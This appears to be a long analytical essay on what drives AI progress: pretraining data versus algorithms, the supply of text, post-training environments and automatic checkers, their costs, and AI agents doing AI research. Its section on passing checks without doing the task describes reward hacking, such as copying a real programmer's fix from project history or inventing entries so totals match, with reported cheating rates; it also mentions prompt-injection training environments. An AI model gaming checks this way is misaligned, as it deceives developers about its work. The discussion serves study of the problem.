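Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 30,000 times as much compute as the largest runs in this experiment. Training takes roughly 6*ND* operations for a model with *N* parameters and *D* tokens of text. At the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 operations are enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens, so a run of that size would not get through it once. OpenWebText, the oldest dataset, was therefore at little disadvantage for being small, and the experiment mainly compared text quality. A run with a hundred times the compute would need 58 billion tokens and would have to go through OpenWebText more than six times.

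Data quality probably matters more for small models too. Bad text uses up their limited capacity, while a large model can still learn from the good parts of a dataset that contains a lot of mediocre text. As with image-text pairs, strict filtering can even hurt a large training run, because it leaves so little text that the model has to train on it dozens of times. This repetition is a bigger problem for frontier developers than the usual ratio of text to parameters suggests. They train on up to 100 times as much text per parameter as would make the best use of training compute, because the resulting smaller models are cheaper to run.

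The ranking also depended on the choice of test. The Pile, a dataset of 22 sources including patents, court opinions, scientific papers and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han weren't surprised, since patents and code do little to help a model answer English multiple-choice questions. A test of programming or legal reasoning would probably have produced a different ranking and different multipliers.

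The experiment also favours data by giving no credit to work that makes big training runs possible, which accounts for much of the research on models since 2019. Without this work, gradients blow up, memory runs out, or training becomes hopelessly slow across thousands of chips. A method that keeps very large runs stable may be useless at 10^19 operations but indispensable at 10^25. The experiment also ignores methods that make a model cheaper to run. Another omission has the opposite effect and favours models. Most of the datasets are different selections from the same public scrape, Common Crawl, so the experiment leaves out the data that laboratories commission from experts or generate with models.

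### Two ideas that needed scale

Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency in language models improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the individual ideas behind that gain. They started with a small transformer and changed one component at a time, such as the optimiser, the normalisation or the way the network represents word order. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move from the older LSTM design to the transformer, improved it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so here too the combined gain was only about a third of the product.

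Including published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs (a factor of 2), better datasets (3) and better tokenisers (1.6) brought the total to about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

Their explanation is that some ideas help more at larger scale. When they trained both designs at a range of sizes, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The transformer's curve was steeper, whereas Hestness and colleagues had found nothing that changed the slope of a learning curve. Most of the newer tweaks fit that earlier finding, and a transformer stripped of its main improvements since 2017 had almost the same slope as a modern one.

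The other idea that helped more at scale was a better way to divide compute between model size and text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and text should grow in equal proportion, a rule now named after their model, Chinchilla. Following the old advice did little harm to small models but more to large ones. At 2023 compute levels, switching to the Chinchilla rule gave a 3.7-fold gain. This gain is hard to attribute to either algorithms or data, because it came from discovering that large models had been trained on too little text.

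Extended to 2023 levels of compute, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the reconstruction is

352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360.

The transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of this on a logarithmic scale. The figures 3,360 and 22,000 differ by a factor of 6.5, and better data could explain part of that difference.

The factor of 352 is an extrapolation. Ho notes that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations, so the factor holds only if the curves stay straight for another five orders of magnitude. An LSTM tuned as thoroughly as today's transformers might also have done better. Still, the finding changes how to interpret any annual rate of progress. If compute grows every year, an idea from 2017 looks more valuable every year, even without any new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a mixture-of-experts transformer.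 Its efficiency appears to improve by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

The distortion from scale is smaller over short periods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies compare each new model with the scaling curve of the previous year's methods. In a made-up example, a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and last year's methods would have needed 10^26 to match it, a gain of 3.3. To remove the effect of scale, the company would test the new methods at last year's 10^25 operations, where they might match the old methods at 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of 2.5. With numbers like these, the effect of scale would make an acceleration in AI progress seem only modestly more likely.

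### Where the accounts conflict

The two experiments roughly agree that changes in model design since 2019 have made transformers a few times more efficient at small scale. The largest item on Gundlach and colleagues' list doesn't appear in the crossed experiment because that experiment started from GPT-2, which was already a transformer.

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets. For the contribution of data, they took a factor of at most three from the literature, which they consider highly uncertain. It rests on a 2024 study by Li and colleagues, who compared web datasets by training language models with 10^20 to 10^22 operations. Most of the older datasets were within a factor of three of one another, although Li and colleagues reported a factor of ten for their own new one. Patel and Han, by contrast, found a factor of 12 with much smaller models and more recent data. Both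 figures could be right if careful selection helps less as models grow. In that case, data's share at the frontier would be smaller than 72%, at least for data filtered from the web.

Ho thinks that data and scale-dependent ideas were both important, but isn't sure that either explanation works quantitatively. Models had been improving for a year without much growth in training compute, which favours the data explanation, because ideas that help more at larger scale can't explain progress when scale isn't growing.

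A laboratory with a million automated researchers and a fixed number of chips would benefit if Patel and Han are right. The researchers could search for better selections of text by testing them on small models, provided they allowed for filters that stop working at scale. They could also invent a hundred successors to the transformer, but even the best might look no better than the transformer, or look worse, in training runs of 10^18 operations. Gundlach and colleagues note that a shortage of compute would make such ideas hard to discover as well as hard to use.

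### How much text is left

Filtering only selects from existing pages, and developers are using those up. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for quality and for how many times a model can usefully train on the same text. They projected that the largest training datasets would match this stock sometime between 2026 and 2032.

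The size of the stock matters less than it seems. If a developer trains on *D* tokens, the stock is *S*, and datasets grow 2.5-fold a year, as Bengio and colleagues report, the text lasts

ln(*S*/*D*)/ln(2.5) years.

For a training set that starts at 30 trillion tokens, a stock of 300 trillion lasts 2.5 years. More than tripling the stock to 1,000 trillion extends that by 16 months, to 3.8 years.

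Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training a language model on the same text up to four times worked almost as well as training it on new text, and that further repeats helped less and less.

Models can also write training text, such as clear versions of messy web pages, or exercises with worked solutions in subjects that the web covers badly. Besides Qwen3, Millidge cites Microsoft's small Phi models as evidence of how much a model can gain from better data at the same size and amount of compute.

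A related technique is distillation, in which a new model learns from the output of a stronger one. Ho's example is DistilBERT, a language model with 40% fewer parameters than the original BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's performance and took about 3% as much compute to train. The usual measures count this as software progress, but the 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT needed to learn from. Distillation is therefore most valuable to a laboratory that is behind and can learn from a leader's model. The leader has no stronger model to learn from, but it can use compute to make data by letting its own best model think for longer about each example and training the next model on the results. It still needs a way to tell good results from bad ones.

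Researchers do not yet know how far synthetic text can extend the supply of human text. In machine translation, Bansal and colleagues found that synthetic sentences became less valuable relative to human ones as the required translation quality rose. Patel and Han did not test synthetic text, but they suggest comparing training on a small, excellent dataset that a model has expanded with training on the same dataset repeated several times. If expansion adds little, they expect the main source of pretraining progress to stall, though they have no particular reason to think this will happen.

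### The fall in loss during 2026

Pretraining did not stall in 2026. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which included a record of the company's pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki argues that most AI techniques draw on intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on a very large body of data, and that laboratories should track the predictor directly. The loss is measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, held out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At these losses, the typical probability a model gives the correct next token is 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

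Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines to the published losses, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Ordinary scaling laws would have predicted that the fall would slow down.

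OpenAI's loss curve was nearly flat before 2026. GPT-5.2 predicted the test code little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). OpenAI's models improved enormously in those years, so nearly all the improvement must have come after pretraining. For example, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also notes that the measure omits such gains. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply, and it also falls over time.

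Some of the bend might come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and a loss averaged over tokens depends on how long the tokens are. If the new tokens were longer, each would be harder to predict, and the chart would understate progress around that change. The philosopher Toby Ord has worried that the whole curve's shape is an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that the held-out sample is small. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that this accounts for the shape.

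The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and trained on compute it had not been able to use before. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition. That date is close to where Cotra and Denain's line bends. If gw is right, the steep part of the curve comes from this delayed progress rather than from AI speeding up its own development, and should not last. gw does not insist on this explanation but thinks METR should have treated it as the default.

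The fall in OpenAI's loss looks too large for an ordinary year's growth in compute. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), by the coding-model company Magic, reports the company's own scaling results. On private code, each of the first two tenfold increases in compute cut Magic's loss by 9% or 10%, and the next cut it by 4%. At 0.156 a year, OpenAI's loss would fall about 17% from GPT-4's level in the first year. A fall that large would take about a hundred times the compute at Magic's faster rate, and far more at the slower rate. Training compute at the frontier has been growing about fivefold a year. Unless OpenAI had an extraordinary amount of unused compute, better software must have caused much of the fall. The comparison is rough because the two companies used different code and different training recipes.

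Better data could account for a substantial part of that software progress, because the test is sensitive to what is in the training data. A training set with more code, or with code more like OpenAI's, would lower the loss on OpenAI's codebase even if the model got no better at predicting anything else. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as an example of the unglamorous choices that may still improve pretraining. Newer models may also have been trained on code that uses newer programming libraries. If the test code uses those libraries, GPT-3.5 was at a disadvantage unrelated to its algorithms, though this would lower the loss gradually over the years rather than suddenly in 2026.

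Magic's compute savings can depend heavily on the subject tested. The company matched the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute, and calls the gain algorithmic efficiency. But the saving was 48-fold on private code and 127-fold on mathematical reasoning. Against another open model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, it was 47-fold on the code and only 15-fold on the mathematics. A purely algorithmic improvement would probably help about equally across subjects, so the uneven savings suggest that the models were trained on different data. Nemotron's data may have included much more mathematics than DeepSeek's.

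Pachocki thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027, and Lorica reports that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to them. The 2026 curve doesn't yet show whether such advances would be in algorithms or data. Raschka would like to see the curve plotted against training compute, which would separate software progress from spending. To then separate the effects of algorithms and data, OpenAI would have to train one model with GPT-4's recipe on the text it uses now, and another with its current recipe on the text it used for GPT-4.

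## Expert demonstrations, training environments and automatic checkers

After pretraining, a language model can continue almost any text, but it may respond to a question with more questions. Post-training teaches it to answer questions, follow instructions and carry out long tasks. The web contains little data suited to this, so laboratories have to make or buy it.

Kourabi and Patel (2026) write in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and depended on post-training for about 18 months of gains.

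### From demonstrations to practice

InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, shows how the first steps work. About 40 contractors helped to produce demonstrations of good answers for some 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. Next, the model wrote several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked the answers. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their preferences. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

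1/(1 + e^(*r*_B − *r*_A)).

If A scores two points more than B, the reward model predicts an 88% chance that a contractor will prefer A. During reinforcement learning, the language model then generated new answers, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

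A reward model can score millions of answers, but its scores only approximate the judgments of the people who ranked a small initial set. For mathematics and programming, laboratories could replace it with an automatic checker, a program that compares the final answer with the correct one or runs a test suite. OpenAI trained o1 on such problems in 2024.

Barber and Denain, who gathered answers for Epoch AI from 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers, describe how the approach spread to office work. A training environment gives the model a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, and tasks, each with instructions and a scoring rule. The model attempts each task many times. Training compares the attempts and makes the model more likely to act as it did in the successful ones.

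If a model fails every attempt at a task, there is no success to compare with the failures. When a model succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 64 attempts, this is 73% for a task the model solves 2% of the time, but only 6% for one it solves 0.1% of the time. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed therefore wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%. One suggested dropping a task once the rate reached about 70%. The supply of tasks therefore has to keep changing as the model improves.

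### Building one environment

Suppose a laboratory wants a model that can close a company's monthly accounts. Engineers first copy an accounting program and fill it with the invoices, bank statements and emails of an imaginary company. Kourabi and Patel estimate that a simple website copy costs about $20,000 and report that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a good copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Most of this work is programming, which AI can speed up, but another interviewee complained that many suppliers let AI generate buggy websites that are useless for training. Once the copy works, it can support hundreds of tasks.

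An accountant then invents the month's problems. She might put one invoice in the wrong month and have a supplier bill twice for the same delivery. She writes the request as a manager would, does the job herself and records the correct balances. A program can then compare the model's balances with hers. If the job includes a memo explaining the discrepancies, she also writes a rubric, perhaps with a point for spotting the duplicate bill. A language model grades the memo against the rubric.

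The laboratory now runs its model on the task, say 64 times. If the model never succeeds, the task may be impossible, so a second accountant has to solve it without seeing the answer. If it succeeds, someone needs to read the successful attempts, because the model may have found the file with the answers or invented an entry that makes the totals match. The engineers fix the loophole and run the task again. One founder told Barber and Denain that checking for such cheating takes "many many iterations".

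The experts therefore spend most of their hours inventing the case, working through it, writing the rubric and judging suspicious successes. Tasks usually cost between $200 and $2,000. A million automated researchers could copy the software, run the trials and draft cases. They would still need the accountant to describe mistakes that real companies make but nobody has written up.

Programming needs fewer of these hours because programmers have already done the work for other reasons. Kourabi and Patel describe how SWE-rebench, a public collection of programming tasks for training, was built from old code changes. Its makers started with 450,000 changes from 30,000 software projects. They kept the changes that solved a described problem and came with tests, and a language model worked out how to install each project. A task counted as valid only if at least one test failed before the programmer's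 fix, every failing test passed after it, and nothing else broke. This left 21,336 tasks, about one for every 21 of the original changes. DeepSeek used a similar number, 24,667 tasks from the code-sharing site GitHub, to train its V3.2 model.

### What laboratories spend

The growth of Mercor, which recruits specialists to produce and grade training data, shows how fast the market for expert work has grown. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, and that about 91% came from makers of foundation models. By June its annualized revenue had passed $2 billion, according to *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026). Contractors receive 60% to 70% of what Mercor bills, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026).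 If they earn $100 an hour on average, two thirds of the half-year's revenue would pay for about 4 million hours, or roughly 4,000 people working full time over those six months.

Laboratories still spend much more on compute. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*, OpenAI expected its training costs to rise from over $9 billion in 2025 to perhaps $19 billion in 2026. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's research compute in 2025 at $4.1 billion. Sacra's total for Anthropic's compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026 includes the cost of serving customers.

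| Spending | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Model makers' payments to Mercor | First half of 2026 | About $560 million |
| Anthropic, training environments (discussed) | Year from September 2025 | Over $1 billion |
| Anthropic, research compute | 2025 | $4.1 billion |
| Anthropic, all compute and infrastructure | January to September 2026 | $18.8 billion |
| OpenAI, training (forecast) | 2026 | Up to $19 billion |

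Estimates of OpenAI's data spending differ. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* mentions a forecast of $500 million a year for training data, with less in later years. That would be 3% to 6% of the training costs above. But Epoch AI puts the data-related costs of OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions. The forecast may leave out training environments or the staff who build data in-house. Laboratories also use compute to make data. Transformer cites guesses that this takes around 20% of their compute, which would imply billions of dollars more for each company.

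Zhu and Kang reach the opposite conclusion in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. They found that labelling companies' revenues in 2024 were about 3.1 times the compute cost of training six leading models. However, they counted these companies' revenue from all customers, but only the compute for each model's final training run. Epoch AI has found that final runs are a minority of research compute, because laboratories use more on experiments and on producing data. Zhu and Kang's argument is stronger for small projects. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, took $360 of compute to train, while they estimate that its 600 annotated examples would cost about $60,000.

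A small share of the budget can still hold up the rest if the inputs complement each other. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, calculate what a laboratory spends on a task after buying it. They assume 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at the $15 per million tokens that customers paid for the model Grok 4:

64 × 500,000 × $15/1,000,000 = $480.

If the laboratory uses the task in five training runs, that comes to $2,400. Saving a few hundred dollars by using a worse task would then lose money overall if the task wasted that compute. Erdil and colleagues sell environments, so they have an interest in this conclusion. The price customers pay may also be well above a laboratory's own costs. Erdil and colleagues predicted that laboratories would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task, which is more than most of Barber and Denain's interviewees quoted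 some months later.

By the same calculation, the cost of compute would limit what automated researchers could do even if their labour were free. If each of a million researchers wrote one task a day, training on a day's output would use $2.4 billion of compute. They would have to throw away nearly all the tasks, so they would need a cheap way to tell which were worth keeping.

### Are there enough experts?

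Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading AI companies. One of its projects trains models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads. The tasks have to contain attacks that work, so the company needs specialists in breaking AI systems. McIntyre told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire", and that trying to produce environments too quickly yields "slop". Transformer also reports that recordings of specialists at their normal work, an alternative to purpose-built environments, are likely to be too unstructured for current training methods.

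Barber and Denain heard a slightly different account from one founder, who said that finding experts "isn't that hard" compared with managing them and checking their work. For example, contractors may use a language model to write the tasks they are paid to write, which leaves the laboratory with data it could have generated itself. Both accounts could be true. Accountants who can close the books are easy to find, and Mercor has more than 5 million people on its lists, but very few people can invent a new kind of attack on a language model.

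Many occupations have hardly any public tests for AI agents. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks to 923 American occupations and found that only 208 had a task with at least five test prompts. Those 208 included 29 of the 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but 12 of the 89 among healthcare practitioners. Laboratories' private environments may cover far more, and Mercor profits from filling the gaps. Even so, filling each gap would require someone who knows the work.

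A million automated researchers would relieve some of these shortages sooner than others. A program can easily check whether a prompt injection made an agent give away a password, so models good enough at attacking could search for new attacks themselves, and the shortage of red teamers would matter less. Shortages would last longer where there is no such simple check, as with a nurse's judgement about which patient to see first.

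### Learning from games, proofs and tests

AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned without human games. For each position, its network estimated how promising each move was and who would win. Before each move, a search program used these estimates to examine about 800 continuations, which usually led to a better choice than the network's estimates alone. At the end of the game, the rules determined the winner. The network then trained to choose the moves that the search had favoured and to predict the result. The improved network made the next search stronger, and because the program played against itself, its opponent was always equally strong.

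DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate them. The rules of chess determined the result of each game, so no human had to label the data. In Go, a similar program won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. That version had learned partly from human games.

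Language models can learn from a comparable loop. A model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks the attempts, and the model trains on what passed. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that this had raised a model's score on an American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0% without demonstrations of how to reason, which is the part that takes a mathematician's time to write. The model had already been pretrained on a great deal of human mathematics, and the problems came with known answers.

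Lean, a proof checker, also removes the need for a known answer. A mathematician or a model writes a proof in Lean's formal language, and the program checks whether every step follows from the rules. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Experts did not know the right answer in advance, so they could not have labelled it. The researcher Sophie Huiberts (2026) reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Lean accepted the proof.

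Little is public about the human data behind that result. Kourabi and Patel write that an earlier OpenAI model, which reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, benefited from large amounts of mathematics and code data. DeepMind has published more about AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad. The system first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on some 300,000 proof steps that people had written in Lean. To create practice problems, a language model translated about a million problems written by people into 80 million formal statements, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one. Mistranslations did little harm because they were usually still problems with definite answers, and Lean would reject any false proof.

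AlphaProof therefore needed many human questions but comparatively few human proofs. It also relied on Mathlib, a library of mathematical definitions that volunteers have spent years writing so that Lean can check proofs about the objects they define. In a new branch of mathematics, somebody has to write those definitions first and confirm that the formal statements mean what mathematicians intended. Automated researchers could write most of the definitions, but mistakes in them would be harder to catch, because Lean would still accept valid proofs about the wrong objects.

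### Tasks that models set themselves

If models could write their own problems as well as solve them, laboratories would need even less from people. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Absolute Zero*. One model wrote short Python programs and turned them into puzzles, such as predicting a program's output or finding an input that would produce a given output. It earned more reward for writing puzzles it solved only occasionally, and none for those it always or never solved. A computer ran the programs to check the answers. Trained without outside problems, a model with 7 billion parameters gained 5 points on programming tests and 15 on mathematics tests, although the training included no mathematics problems. The average gain grew with model size, from about 6 points at 3 billion parameters to 13 at 14 billion.

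Some of that gain may have come from skills the model already had. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained a mathematics model from the same Qwen2.5 family and rewarded its answers at random. Its score on a standard test rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards did little for models from other families. Practice can evidently bring out methods a model learned in pretraining, even when the tasks and scores carry no information.

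*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removed the checker as well. One copy of a model wrote mathematics questions, another answered each several times, and the most common answer counted as correct. A model with 4 billion parameters gained 6.5 points on mathematics tests over three rounds, but about 5.5 of these came in the first round. As the questions got harder, the share of majority answers that were right fell from 79% to 63%, so the model was increasingly training on its own mistakes. A Python interpreter, by contrast, is as reliable on hard programs as on easy ones.

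Models can also write realistic programming tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-smith, which creates tasks by adding bugs to working software, for example by removing a loop or reversing an old fix. It keeps a bug only if it breaks an existing test. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained one model to plant bugs and then repair them. The model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real programming problems, and 7.8 on a harder test. Throughout training, it did better than a model that practised on human-written problem descriptions and tests from the same software. This is good evidence that model-made tasks can replace commissioned ones in programming, although the model still started from software that people had written.

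These experiments mostly measured carry-over to other tests with definite answers. R-Zero's mathematics practice raised scores on general reasoning tests by 7.5 points, but a program could mark those tests too. GDPval, an OpenAI test covering 44 occupations, is closer to work that a program can't mark. Experts compare a model's work, such as a tax return or slide deck, with a professional's. By January 2026 they preferred GPT-5.2's work or called it a tie about 71% of the time, according to Kourabi and Patel. Laboratories also hire experts to write tasks like these for training, so the score doesn't show how much carried over from mathematics and code. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* noted in 2025 that laboratories commonly pay for new data that looks almost identical to popular tests.

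In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge describes a future where models are extremely good at whatever people put into a training environment and disappointing elsewhere. Millidge thinks this is unlikely, because reinforcement learning already produces some skills that generalise. John Schulman, who led the early work on training ChatGPT with human ratings, agrees that this future is the most likely way for progress to stall. He thinks areas where models have weaker judgement or can't check their own work well enough still hold them back.

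### Passing the check without doing the task

Automatic checkers measure something close to what the developer wants, and a model can learn to exploit the difference. Barber and Denain give the example of a programming task built from an old bug. If the simulated computer still has the project's complete history, the model can look up the real programmer's fix and copy it. The copied fix passes the tests, so training makes the model more likely to look for the answer next time.

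Loopholes in a checker do more harm on harder tasks. If a model exploits a loophole in 1% of its attempts and solves the task honestly in 20%, then 1/(1 + 20), or about 5%, of its rewarded attempts are cheats. If it solves the task honestly only 1% of the time, half are cheats, even though it exploits the loophole no more often. A scoring rule that was good enough can therefore start training models to cheat as tasks get harder.

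Current models differ greatly in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan tested them in 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The low rates suggest that developers can prevent much of this cheating. But even a 0.8% rate matters during training, because a model may make millions of attempts and each rewarded cheat makes further cheating more likely.

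Writing a checker is thus a form of data curation. Someone has to decide what counts as success, collect examples of false success and revise the rule, much as the makers of speech datasets read bad transcripts to learn what to filter. Automated researchers could speed this up by having some models look for ways to exploit a scoring rule while others fix it. They could do this continuously where success has a precise definition. For the accountant's memo, they would first need to know whether an unusual explanation was a clever reading of the books or an evasion, and a rubric may not be enough to tell. Kourabi and Patel report that some companies already have models write rubrics, although in early 2026 laboratories mainly used ones written by people.

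### Where checks are cheap

How easily work can be checked has little to do with how easy it is to do. Mathematicians failed for decades to settle the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, but Lean could check the disproof. No program can determine as reliably whether a slide deck will persuade a client.

| Work | What decides whether it succeeded | What people still have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | The rules | Nothing, once someone has programmed the rules |
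| Formal proof | A proof checker | Definitions and the intended statement |
| Fixing a bug | A test suite | Tests that cover what users need |
| Monthly accounts | Correct balances | An invented case and a worked solution |
| Legal advice | A rubric or a lawyer's opinion | Judgement, on which lawyers may differ |
| A new drug | A clinical trial | Patients and years of waiting |

A single job can fall into several rows. Barber and Denain quote a researcher who says that many programs may pass the same tests even though some are much better designed than others. A laboratory that trained a model only to pass tests would get code that works, but might later find that nobody could maintain it.

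Simulations have a similar weakness. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is far more complex than any simulator. This objection is weak for chess, where the simulator is the whole game, and for programming, where the model practises on real software. It is stronger for a simulated sales office where language models play the customers, since they may accept late deliveries more readily than real customers would. Waymo's simulated drivers might similarly brake more readily than real ones.

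Some fields without an easy way to check answers have records of past outcomes. Hospitals hold old scans along with the results of the biopsies that followed, and courts publish their rulings. A laboratory with permission to use such records could hide the outcome, have a model predict it and score the prediction automatically, without waiting for new patients or new trials. This method can't score a treatment that no doctor tried or an argument that no lawyer made, because no outcome was recorded.

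## AI agents that do AI research

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, running programs and reading the results before it decides what to do next. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) think agents may well take over AI research before most other work, because it happens mostly on computers, has many clear measures of success, and is the work AI companies know best. By late 2026, agents were doing enough AI research for the companies to publish figures on it.

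### How much of the work agents do

In March 2026, AI did about 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with people supervising only from a distance. By August the share was 26%, according to Chan and colleagues. AI also wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering a model, such as writing code and overseeing training, from the research behind it, and the code figure mostly measures engineering.

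IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic estimated the share of its AI research and development led by its own model, Claude. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its work records, chat messages and documents of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude examined how staff did each kind of task and how much of it they left to AI. A separate copy of Claude then graded the findings on a scale from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no people). About 26% of the work reached AL4, where AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. None reached AL5.

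The index therefore measures who does the work, as judged by one of the company's own models, but not how much each task matters. The sample may also miss decisions that left no written trace, such as dropping an idea.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the people's. These figures count all running time, including time when an agent makes no progress. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

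The best source of evidence on results is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. METR's estimate of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models.

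METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That counts only weakly against a severe data shortage, because much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Automatic checkers make training data for such tasks easy to produce, so a shortage of data for other kinds of work would hardly show up in that evidence.

Nobody knows how much a given gain in staff productivity speeds up AI progress. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as people working about 40 times as fast, but guesses that 5 times as fast would be enough. If progress doubles when people work 40 times as fast, Amdahl's law implies that faster work can't speed up about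 49% of the process. If 5 times as fast is enough, that share is 38%. METR's later finding fits the lower figure better, unless Anthropic's staff had become ten times more productive in the meantime. Neither percentage separates time spent waiting for data from time spent waiting for chips.

### Good papers about weak experiments

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let three coding agents do whole research projects with little guidance. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code, running models from early 2026. Each agent attempted 13 computer science topics, from compilers to computer vision, three times. In each attempt, it had to find an idea, plan and run the experiments, and write a paper. The 117 papers cost about $9 each.

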